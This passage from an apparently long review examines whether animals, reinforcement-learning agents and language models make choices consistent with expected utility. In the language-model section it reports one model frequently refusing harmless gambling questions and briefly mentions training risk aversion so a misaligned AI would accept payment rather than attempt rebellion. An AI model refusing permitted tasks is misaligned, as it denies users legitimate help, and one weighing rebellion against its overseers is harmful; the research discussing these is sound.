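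Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that in nature a predator can abandon a chase once it knows the prey will escape. Suppose finding prey takes 1 second and a chase takes 10. One kind of prey is caught 50% of the time, but the predator learns the result only at the end of the chase. Another kind is caught 20% of the time, but the predator knows immediately whether the chase will succeed. By abandoning hopeless chases, it can catch 4 of the second kind a minute, compared with 2.7 of the first. If it had to finish every chase, it would catch 1.1 of the second kind a minute.

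This preference violates monotonicity if outcomes are defined only by whether the animal gets food. Rank-dependent utility satisfies monotonicity, so it doesn't explain the preference either.

### Pessimism in fluctuating environments

Rank-dependent utility may describe another effect of changing environments. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that environmental fluctuations make organisms behave as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. Suppose one strategy always leaves two offspring, while another leaves three in good years and one in bad years. If good and bad years are equally common, both average two, but over one good and one bad year the first multiplies the lineage by four and the second by three.

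The second strategy's growth factor is √3 ≈ 1.73 a year. A pessimist with linear utility would value it at 1.73 by giving the bad year a weight of 63% instead of 50%. Logarithmic utility gives the same value using the true 50% odds. If good years brought nine offspring instead of three, the growth factor would be 3, and the pessimist would need a weight of 75%. Logarithmic utility therefore matches both cases, which linear utility can't do with one fixed weighting function. In this simple case, the pessimism gives no reason to abandon expected utility.

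*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* simulated selection on attitudes to risk, probability weighting and randomness of choice. Its results suggest that risk neutrality may be best when payoffs are stationary, but other attitudes to risk can become competitive under stronger selection. This is consistent with the idea that changing environments matter, though competition could matter too.

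### Noise, limited computation and later tests

Inconsistent choices may instead be mistakes that reduce fitness too little for selection to remove. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individual people is lacking, partly because random variation in choices can look like a preference cycle.

Limits on computation can make the frequency of mistakes depend on which options are present. In the model by Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017), the brain divides each option's value by a normalisation factor before random errors affect the choice. Suppose two options are worth 6 and 4, and the factor is the total value on offer. Their normalised values differ by 0.2, but adding a third option worth 10 halves the difference to 0.1. An animal will then confuse the original two options more often,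 though it will still choose the better one more often than the worse.

A stable cycle of preferences can also come from a limit in the nervous system rather than from adaptation to changing food supplies. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* found one in a nematode worm. At particular doses of three odours, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The study traced such behaviour to interactions within single sensory neurons.

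The explanations predict different results when the environment changes. In the two-hour example, the forager prefers A to C only if C has less than a 58% chance of lasting. Above that, it prefers C to both other foods and the cycle disappears. If ordinary noise caused the cycle, there would be no reason to expect a change at that point. Latty suggested a similar experiment, in which animals learn to forage for items with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

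Fawcett and colleagues predict that many biases will be stronger in species from strongly fluctuating environments. For example, specialist fruit-eaters and nectar-feeders should show some of these biases more than grazing animals do, because their food comes in short-lived clumps. The researchers also propose breeding fruit flies or nematodes for many generations under different patterns of change, which would be the biological equivalent of the graded training experiment.

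The comparison between species is hard to interpret. Honeybees that expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had the weaker one. Researchers have found such contrast effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The difference could reflect the species' environments, or it could arise because related species share brain mechanisms.

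Later tests have often found consistent choices:

- In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish had transitive preferences among three males. Random choice would produce about 30.
- *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* measured transitivity across whole networks of mates. Male flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in a transitive order, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*.
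- The nematode study itself used GARP, which tests choices between different amounts as well as different foods. The worms chose as if they were maximising utility, despite the cycle that other researchers had found with odours.
- *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys violated transitivity less when they were hungry. This could be because food matters more to a hungry monkey, so random errors have less influence on its choices.

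These results count against the idea that animals from complex environments are generally intransitive. They don't refute the persistence model, because it predicts cycles only for certain values and probabilities, and none of these experiments varied how long the options lasted.

### Natural selection and reinforcement learning

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both retain behaviour that worked in past environments, and neither reliably corrects mistakes in situations that never arose. Meta-training is the closest parallel to the biological case, because training across many tasks corresponds roughly to evolution and adaptation within an episode corresponds to an animal's learning.

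However, a designer specifies an artificial agent's reward, while biologists disagree about whether natural selection maximises anything. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea that it maximises fitness has a poor reputation in population genetics but remains widespread elsewhere in biology. Selection can also favour long-run growth over the average number of offspring, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning optimises for average return.

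The persistence mechanism should carry over to trained agents despite these differences, because it requires only that the agent maximise total reward in an environment where present options predict later ones. Hunger-based valuation carries over less easily, because an agent that can observe its own hunger can learn a separate value for food at each hunger level and use the right one during the test. The bias is more likely if the reward depends on hunger but the agent can't observe it, or if the agent fails to generalise from one hunger level to another.

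### Recurrent agents in ForageWorld

ForageWorld, a simulated foraging environment, has many of the features that these biologists consider important. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents there with recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The agents moved around a 96-by-96 grid but saw only a 9-by-11 window of it. They had to find water, sleep, avoid predators and eat cows, which appeared in patches that ran out and slowly refilled. Each episode used a new arena.

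The reward at each step depended on four variables: health, food, drink and energy. It was 0.5 when all four were above 5, and fell by 0.2 for each one below 5. An agent therefore has a reason to change its attitude to risk around 5. With food at 3, a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 units is better for the next reward than a sure gain of 1, because only the gamble can lift food above 5. With food at 7, a sure loss of 1 is better than a one-in-three chance of losing 3. An expected-utility maximiser with a step-shaped utility function over food would make the same choices, although an experimenter might see in them a reference point like the one in prospect theory.

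The trained agents began each episode by exploring in loops that gradually covered the arena, then mostly travelled directly between food patches they had already found. Agents without recurrent memory performed much worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a statistical model to find what predicted which patch an agent would revisit. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, and patches where they had seen more cows and eaten less often. They avoided patches where they had met more predators. Being near water made no clear difference.

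The researchers could also predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory state, which they interpret as implicit planning. The prediction worked only when the agents had also been trained to track their own position. In a later post about the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that an agent heading for food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule.

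The study didn't test transitivity, independence or any other axiom of rational choice. Its model of patch choices couldn't have revealed a cycle, because it predicted choices from a weighted sum of each patch's features, which always ranks patches transitively. To look for the persistence effect, researchers could train groups of agents in arenas where patches last for different lengths of time. They could then offer every group the same pairs of patches, with and without a third as a fallback, while keeping the agents' food, drink, energy and health the same.

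## Language models choosing under risk

Language models have had more varied training than any other agents tested for expected-utility maximisation. Developers first train a model to predict text on almost every subject, then use human feedback and reinforcement learning to teach it to answer questions, solve problems and use tools. If varied training alone produced departures from expected utility, language models should show them clearly.

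One difficulty is that the models' training text covers decision theory, including Allais's gambles, the choices people usually make and the argument that those choices are mistakes. A model will show the common-ratio effect if it imitates the people in the experiments but not if it imitates the textbooks, so neither result would reveal much about the effect of rich training.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem with the St Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. A language model that also bids a small amount may be weighing the risk, or it may be repeating the usual human answer. Changing the game helps distinguish these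 explanations. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility for the prize would pay 4 for the original game and 8 if every prize doubled, while a memorised bid might stay the same.

Successive models differ in size, training text and later training, so a trend across generations can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Comparisons between two versions of the same model are more informative, but there are fewer of them.

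### Fitted utilities in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether more capable models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varied randomly around an average. If x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability of choosing x is

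P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more decisive preferences and fewer preference cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The fitted utilities also predicted their choices more accurately.

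To test expected utility, the researchers included lotteries among the options. If a model's choices give $100 a utility of 1.2 and $0 a utility of −0.8, a lottery with an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.2. If the model's choices about the lottery itself give it a utility of 0.5, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller for more capable models. It was also smaller for them when the lottery depended on events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, where its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.68.

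This is an indirect test of the axioms. Choices between certain outcomes show only how a model ranks them, so the spacing of the fitted utilities depends on how often the model chooses inconsistently between the same outcomes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the spacing comes from choices between lotteries. A model could satisfy all four axioms but fail this test if its choices are inconsistent for reasons other than a small difference in utility, such as two outcomes being hard to compare. The average error could also shrink while some pairs of gambles still produced the common-ratio effect.

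Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted its choices much better than the exponential curve used in reinforcement learning. The hyperbolic curve also fitted better in larger models. An agent with such a curve may prefer the larger, later of two distant payments but switch to the smaller, earlier one as it approaches. Its choices can therefore be inconsistent over time without violating independence at any one time.

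*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured only stated preferences, by asking models which outcome they would prefer. It cites work by Yamin and colleagues that examined revealed preferences and found them only moderately coherent.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the fitted utilities influence what models do. They first repeated the procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which prize was on offer.

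The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. This alone doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the prizes, because an agent that loses nothing by writing better might do its best for any worthwhile prize. But the models had room to improve, since urging them to try hard when the prize was funding for a children's hospital produced the better text 77% of the time. Offering a preferred outcome also produced no better writing than offering no prize. The utilities therefore describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, and seem to have little influence on how well they write.

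### Budget choices and irrelevant options

Other tests check the axioms without fitting utilities to particular outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues that tests such as GARP suit language models because a computer can generate any number of choice problems and none needs a correct answer. In earlier work he reviews, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make budget choices involving risk, time, other people's welfare and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

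These tests used two goods and relatively few budgets. In the simulations by Dembo and colleagues, a test with two states was much weaker than one with three. GARP also doesn't test expected utility itself. Andrews describes a stricter test by Echenique and Saito for agents whose beliefs about the probabilities are unknown. In its simplest form, the test compares two purchases. If a risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility buys more of the first security and less of the second in one purchase than in the other, the first security can't have been relatively more expensive in that purchase.

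For example, suppose an agent buys (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1, and (3, 7) at prices 1 and 1. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't afford the second bundle when it bought the first. But it bought 4 units of the first security at a price of 2 and only 3 at a price of 1, while the second security's price was unchanged. No combination of beliefs and a concave utility function can explain both purchases.

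Failing such a test doesn't identify the cause. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a consistency test to a language model, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained Allais's choices by allowing some pairs of options to be incomparable.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. With open models, the researchers could read the network's score for each possible answer instead of inferring preferences from repeated choices.

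Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees. Transitivity held almost perfectly, and the models almost always rejected investments with a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an investment to another position in the list could change its score. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Rank-dependent and weighted utility don't explain these failures, because both ignore the order in which options are listed and value each lottery separately. The task described investments only by their averages and standard deviations, so it couldn't test the independence axiom.

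### A coin flip for 20 tokens

The most detailed evidence on how choices have changed between model generations comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. The models chose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an abstract currency in this game. The sure amount was a whole number from 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers repeated each choice 50 times. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent as the sure amount it would choose half the time.

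Among the full-sized models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among smaller models. The nano series' average fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.6 version was close to risk-neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, although the gamble's expected value is 10. The difference probably comes from the spacing of the offers. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and refuses when it is 11. At 10 the options are equally good, and the models apparently take the sure amount, so the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10. In a related test, several models had a certainty equivalent of 9.50 with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which fits this explanation. A risk-neutral model that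 gambled whenever the options were tied would have a certainty equivalent of 10.5.

The same result is also compatible with slight risk aversion. An agent with utility x^0.9 values the gamble at 9.26 tokens, so it would also choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and take a sure 10 over the gamble. Any exponent between about 0.87 and 1 would produce the same choices. Offers in half-token steps would narrow this range.

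The averages also combine results from different ways of asking the question. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their reasoning before answering or saw all the offers together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

The researchers also measured how much the certainty equivalents varied, in tokens, for four more recent models:

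| Model | Standard deviation across runs | Largest difference from rewording | Difference from option order | Difference from showing offers together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for rewording cover the 80% of versions with the least variable estimates. These numbers are standard deviations and differences, so a larger number means less stability, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. The paper, however, calls them stability scores and describes Claude Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the others.

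### Stakes, beneficiaries and stories

Risk neutrality in the token game didn't always extend to larger sums. In another test, the gamble paid half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, that share rose from about 5% to 15%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

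An expected-utility maximiser could show this pattern, because a single utility function can curve more as the amounts grow. A utility function of x^0.6 produces a premium of about 5%, while a 15% premium requires slightly more curvature than a logarithm has. Probability weighting alone couldn't explain the change, because with linear utility it gives the same percentage premium at every stake.

The choices of five out of nine models also depended on who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when it chose for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Telling the models that their tokens would determine something else, such as extra computing power or money, usually made them more cautious. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. None of this violates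 the axioms if the recipient is part of the outcome.

Mikaelson and colleagues then placed similar gambles in thirteen realistic stories. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one story, the model could make 14 out of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Claude Opus 5 often took the 14. It once explained this choice by writing that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. If that explanation is accurate, the number of decisions doesn't measure the model's utility, and rejecting the gamble needn't conflict with maximising expected utility.

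The researchers excluded a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it often refused to answer. It refused every time in some versions of the token game where the tokens were its own. In the story about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. This effect of order suggests that the refusals came from a safety filter reacting to the wording rather than from incomplete preferences.

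To find out why newer models were more often risk-neutral, the researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Two other language models classified the explanations given for 13,538 choices in which a model picked the option with the lower expected value. For all but three of the models compared, at least 93% of these explanations included an expected value, and the figure was rarely wrong. Older models could therefore usually do the arithmetic, but they gave more weight to other details of the story.

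Newer models gave those details less weight. Among GPT explanations for choosing the option with the higher expected value, the share that made no use of the story rose from 35% to 93%. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice, but these results fit a growing tendency to apply the same procedure to every gamble.

### Distorted probabilities

Every gamble in the benchmark had even odds, so the results can't show how the models treat other probabilities. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.57. A person with the median parameters estimated in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would value it at about 7.5, but so would an expected-utility maximiser with utility x^0.71.

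A 10% chance of 20 tokens would distinguish the person with distorted probabilities from the expected-utility maximiser. The person would overweight the small chance and value the gamble at about 3.0 tokens, while the maximiser would value it at about 0.8. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that tests with even odds may miss such effects and recommend testing small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

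Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the probabilities and estimated weighting functions for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning, or "thinking", before it answers. With thinking switched on, its weighting function and its utility for money were both close to linear, and it showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

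The researchers repeated the test after prompting the model to express fear. It then stopped gambling almost entirely, and they fitted both a more curved utility function and a strongly distorted weighting function. Their choices offered a single prize G with probability p against a sure amount. They assumed a utility of x^ρ and a weighting function w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]. The certainty equivalent is then

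G × exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α],

which depends on β and ρ only through their ratio. Certainty equivalents from such gambles therefore can't show how much of the caution comes from distorted probabilities and how much from curved utility. Gambles with two different prizes could separate them.

### Training for mathematical reasoning

Tak and colleagues also tested several models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often with thinking switched on. This comparison is cleaner than most because the network stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found a similar effect in their resource game, where three reasoning models chose correctly until prompted to answer quickly.

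With thinking switched on, the one remaining apparent departure was Qwen3-4B's strong preference for a known 50% chance of winning over an unknown chance. As with Ellsberg's urns, this preference violates expected utility only if it persists when the winning and losing colours are swapped.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people and with an agent whose choices were calculated to maximise expected payoff. They built the choices from three pairs of gambles that resembled classic experiments but did not copy them, to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers.

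The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Among the leading commercial and open models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with those of the payoff maximiser at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the gambles resembled ones on which people are known not to maximise expected payoff.

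Comparisons of related open models suggest that training for mathematics is a cause of the difference between the conversational and reasoning groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational group, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning group. Similar pairs from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families showed the same difference, and other stages of training seemed to matter less. The models in each pair differ in fewer ways than GPT generations do, though they can still differ in more than one.

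The conversational models' sensitivity to the order of the options is better evidence that they violate expected utility than their distance from the payoff maximiser. Expected utility depends only on the lotteries, and a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would also differ from the payoff maximiser. The researchers also measured consistency between gains and losses, but their formula gives a perfect score to a model that reverses its choice when gains become losses, as a risk-neutral agent does. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function might take the sure option both times and receive the lowest score.

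In another version, the models saw a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Conversational models then chose much more like people, while most reasoning models changed only moderately. Some change is reasonable, because outcomes in a short history can differ from the true odds.

### Training a chosen attitude to risk

Developers can also directly train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

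In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a written description of its character instead of examples of correct choices. The description included statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". One copy of the model, the teacher, received the description in its prompt. Another copy responded to 960 open-ended situations without the description, and training moved its responses towards what the teacher would have written.

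The training target was exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), under which a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38. This is a form of expected utility, so successful training should change the model's attitude to risk without producing the common-ratio effect. The researchers want models to be risk-averse because an AI with bad goals might then accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion.

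The trained models became more risk-averse on numerical choices outside their training data. The effect was stronger in two Gemma models than in two Qwen models. But some of these choices could not closely test the target utility function. In one example, option A has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise pays $28,000. Option B has a 22% chance of the same loss and otherwise pays $890,000.

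With the target utility, the loss contributes about e^700, or 10^304, to the calculation, so the prizes have no effect. A is correct only because the loss is less likely, and a model that only minimised the chance of loss would pass. Dhoot and colleagues also tested choices close to the target's point of indifference, where the amounts matter. The larger Gemma model was too cautious every time on these choices.

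### Five choice models compared

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, compared rival theories on the same choices. Nine language models chose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles with gains and losses of up to £12. The researchers simulated 30 participants for each model and fitted five theories:

- expected monetary value
- expected utility with the same curvature for gains and losses
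- prospect theory with an additional parameter for loss aversion
- prospect theory with separate curvatures for gains and losses as well
- a theory based on the model's own ratings of how each outcome would feel

The version of prospect theory with separate curvatures fitted best for six of the nine models, and the simpler version fitted best for two. None of the theories fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure option, as they apparently did in the token game.

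This looks like evidence for a generalised model, but the fitted versions of prospect theory contained no probability weighting. They valued a gamble with a gain G and a loss L at

½v(G) + ½v(−L),

which is an expected utility with v as the utility function. Each choice stood alone, so treating payoffs as gains and losses made no difference to the outcomes either. Prospect theory fitted better only because its utility function was more flexible.

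Under the rival expected-utility model, losing an amount was exactly as bad as winning it was good. It therefore predicted that a language model would be more likely than not to accept any bet whose gain exceeded its loss, and would be indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing £10. This prediction would not fit a language model that merely declined when the options were tied. Prospect theory can approximate this behaviour with a loss-aversion parameter slightly above 1. The estimate for GPT-5 nano was between 1.005 and 1.04, while Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people was 2.25.

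The models' ratings of feelings were quite different from their choices. When Marks and Vollberg asked about one outcome at a time, most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and ratings for small and large amounts were similar. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. Theories based on these ratings did not reliably predict choices better than theories based on money.

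An early version of this test included a version of Llama 3.1 405B that had not been trained to follow instructions. It also gave stronger ratings to gains than to losses, which is preliminary evidence that the text used to train models contributes to the pattern.

### Whether richer training produces departures

Most of this evidence is against the hypothesis that richer training makes agents depart from expected utility. More capable models have fewer preference cycles, and later GPT models are closer to risk-neutral in the token game. Mathematical training and time to reason both bring choices closer to maximising expected value. Claude Opus 5 is an exception to this trend, but its risk aversion and concern for the recipient are compatible with expected utility. Its choices also change with wording and option order, an inconsistency that rank-dependent and weighted utility don't explain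 either.

The evidence is weaker against the narrower claim that particular features of an environment cause departures from expected-utility maximisation. Predicting text exposes a model to descriptions of investment, bankruptcy and hunger, but the model doesn't lose resources when it predicts badly. Training on mathematics usually rewards a single correct answer, and the usual textbook method for a question about a numerical gamble is to calculate the expected value. The models may have learned this method for such questions without acquiring the same attitude to risk in other tasks. That would explain why details of the story came to matter less as the models improved, and why their stated preferences didn't affect how well they wrote.

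It may also explain why Qwen3-4B was almost risk-neutral with known probabilities but strongly averse to unknown ones. Without a stated probability, a model must choose a prior before it can calculate an expected value.

A better test would train copies of one open model in text-based games that differed in a single feature, such as whether winnings compound or whether the player can go bankrupt. The researchers would give every copy the same arithmetic practice and check that it could still calculate expected values. They would then test the copies on unfamiliar common-ratio pairs, gambles with small probabilities and choices hidden inside longer tasks. If only the copies trained with compounding or bankruptcy violated independence, the knowledge of decision theory that all the copies share couldn't explain the difference.

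## What a departure from expected utility shows

Suppose a trained agent takes a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but takes a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. This pattern, called the common-ratio reversal, doesn't prove that the agent has a preference that violates the independence axiom. The agent might be badly trained, face a different decision problem from the one the experimenter intended, apply a rule that worked in training, or care about something besides the money. Further tests can check each of these explanations. If they rule out all four, the agent probably has a stable preference that violates the axiom.

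### Noise and undertraining

Suppose the agent takes the 3,000 option 90% of the time at high odds and 30% of the time at low odds. Its majority choice changes, so it fails the test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend. They prove that several common kinds of noise can't produce this result in an expected-utility maximiser, provided the errors are as likely to favour one option as the other.

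The frequencies also rule out a utility function that varies from trial to trial. Under each version of the function, the 3,000 option would have the higher expected utility in both pairs or in neither, so the agent would choose it equally often at high and low odds. Similarly, if 100 agents with different random seeds all maximise expected utility but differ in how cautious they are, the same number should choose the 3,000 option in both pairs.

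Systematic errors can still mislead the tester. For example, a risk-neutral agent that hasn't finished learning what the probabilities mean might value sure amounts correctly but treat every other probability as a fifth closer to 50% than it is, so that 80% becomes 74%, 25% becomes 30% and 20% becomes 26%. It would value an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,960 and take a sure 3,000 instead. But it would value a 25% chance of 3,000 at 900 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 1,040, and so choose the 4,000 option. A rank-dependent model would fit these choices perfectly, even though the agent only needs more training.

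Testing the agent at intervals during training, as in the graded experiment, would show this. Once the pull falls below a sixth, the agent will take the 4,000 option in both pairs. If the reversal stops shrinking before then, the agent may need a larger network.

### A different decision problem

The environment might pay the sure 3,000 at once but take one more time step to settle a gamble. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,880, so the agent takes the sure 3,000. At low odds, both options are gambles and the delay affects them equally, so the agent takes the 4,000 option, worth 720, over the 3,000 option, worth 675. The agent is maximising expected discounted reward, as its designers intended, and the experimenter has overlooked the delay. If all the options paid out at the same step, the reversal would disappear.

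A 10% chance that the episode ends before a gamble pays out would have the same effect. Capped losses and foods that may disappear can mislead an observer in similar ways. With an artificial agent, the tester can read the environment's code and calculate the best policy for the test as it actually runs. If that policy includes the reversal, the agent hasn't departed from expected utility.

A quicker check is to replace the sure 3,000 with a 99% chance of 3,000. The delay would then apply to both options, so the agent should switch to the 4,000 option. An agent with the probability weighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people would still choose the 3,000 option. The undertrained agent described above would also switch, so this check can't distinguish a delay from undertraining.

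### A rule carried over from training

Now suppose that every gamble in the test pays out promptly, but in training one in ten went unpaid. An agent that can't tell that conditions have changed will make the same two choices as before. Its rule was right for training but is wrong for the test, like the caution of the urn agents whose training draws were biased against them.

The best test is to train new agents with different rates of non-payment. If the rule explains the reversal, only agents trained with a rate above 6.25% should show the reversal, because at that rate the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth exactly 3,000. Agents trained at 0% and 5% should take the 4,000 option in both pairs, and agents trained at 10% should switch between pairs.

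Retraining the original agent on the test gambles is faster, but the result is harder to interpret, because rewarding the 4,000 option for long enough would change almost any agent's choice, even if the agent had a stable preference against it. The tester should therefore look at choices the agent hasn't practised. If the agent has learned that gambles now pay in full, it should also start to prefer a 50% chance of 1,000 to a sure 480, but it may not if it has only memorised the answers to two questions.

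### Outcomes that include the rejected option

A guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large slice is gone. These preferences seem inconsistent if the experimenter describes each outcome only as the slice taken. They make sense if the guest is too polite to take the largest slice available, and so also cares about what is left for others.

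An agent that makes the common-ratio reversal might similarly care about what it gave up. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) define an outcome to include both the option chosen and the result each available option would have produced. They prove that preferences among lotteries over these larger outcomes can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still produce the reversal. For example, a doctor with such preferences may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to fail to save one with the old drug.

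If each option has its own independent draw, an agent that loses the 80% gamble always misses out on 3,000, while one that loses the 20% gamble misses out on 3,000 only a quarter of the time. The low-odds pair is therefore no longer the high-odds pair mixed with a fixed chance of the same outcome, so the independence axiom doesn't require the agent to rank the options the same way in both pairs.

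Koch and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that David Bell proposed in 1982. If an agent receives y when the other option would have paid z, its utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where a larger λ means stronger regret. With λ = 0.003, the expected utilities are:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | −23,664 |
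| 20% chance of 4,000 | −820 |

The agent takes the sure 3,000 at high odds and the chance of 4,000 at low odds. This explanation also makes new predictions, which a tester can check:

- *A shared draw*: let one draw from 100 tickets settle both low-odds options. Tickets 1 to 20 win under the 4,000 option and tickets 1 to 25 win under the 3,000 option. The odds are the same as before, but the 3,000 option now pays whenever the 4,000 option does. Its expected utility is 746, compared with 395 for the 4,000 option, so the reversal disappears. An agent that distorts probabilities would still reverse, because it ignores how the draws are linked.
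- *A long shot*: with λ = 0.003, missing out on an extra 4,000 is as bad as losing about 163,000, and regret grows steeply with the amount missed. The agent should therefore prefer a 1% chance of 8,000 to a sure 3,000.

If either prediction fails, this formula with this value of λ doesn't explain the agent's choices.

Koch and colleagues also identify the extra axiom that excludes regret. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two situations if it takes the same option and has the same chances of each payoff in both, whatever the other options would have paid. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would never pay a small fee to replace the rejected sure 3,000 with a sure 100 before playing the 80% gamble, so a tester could check the axiom by offering that swap.

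### When redescription empties the theory

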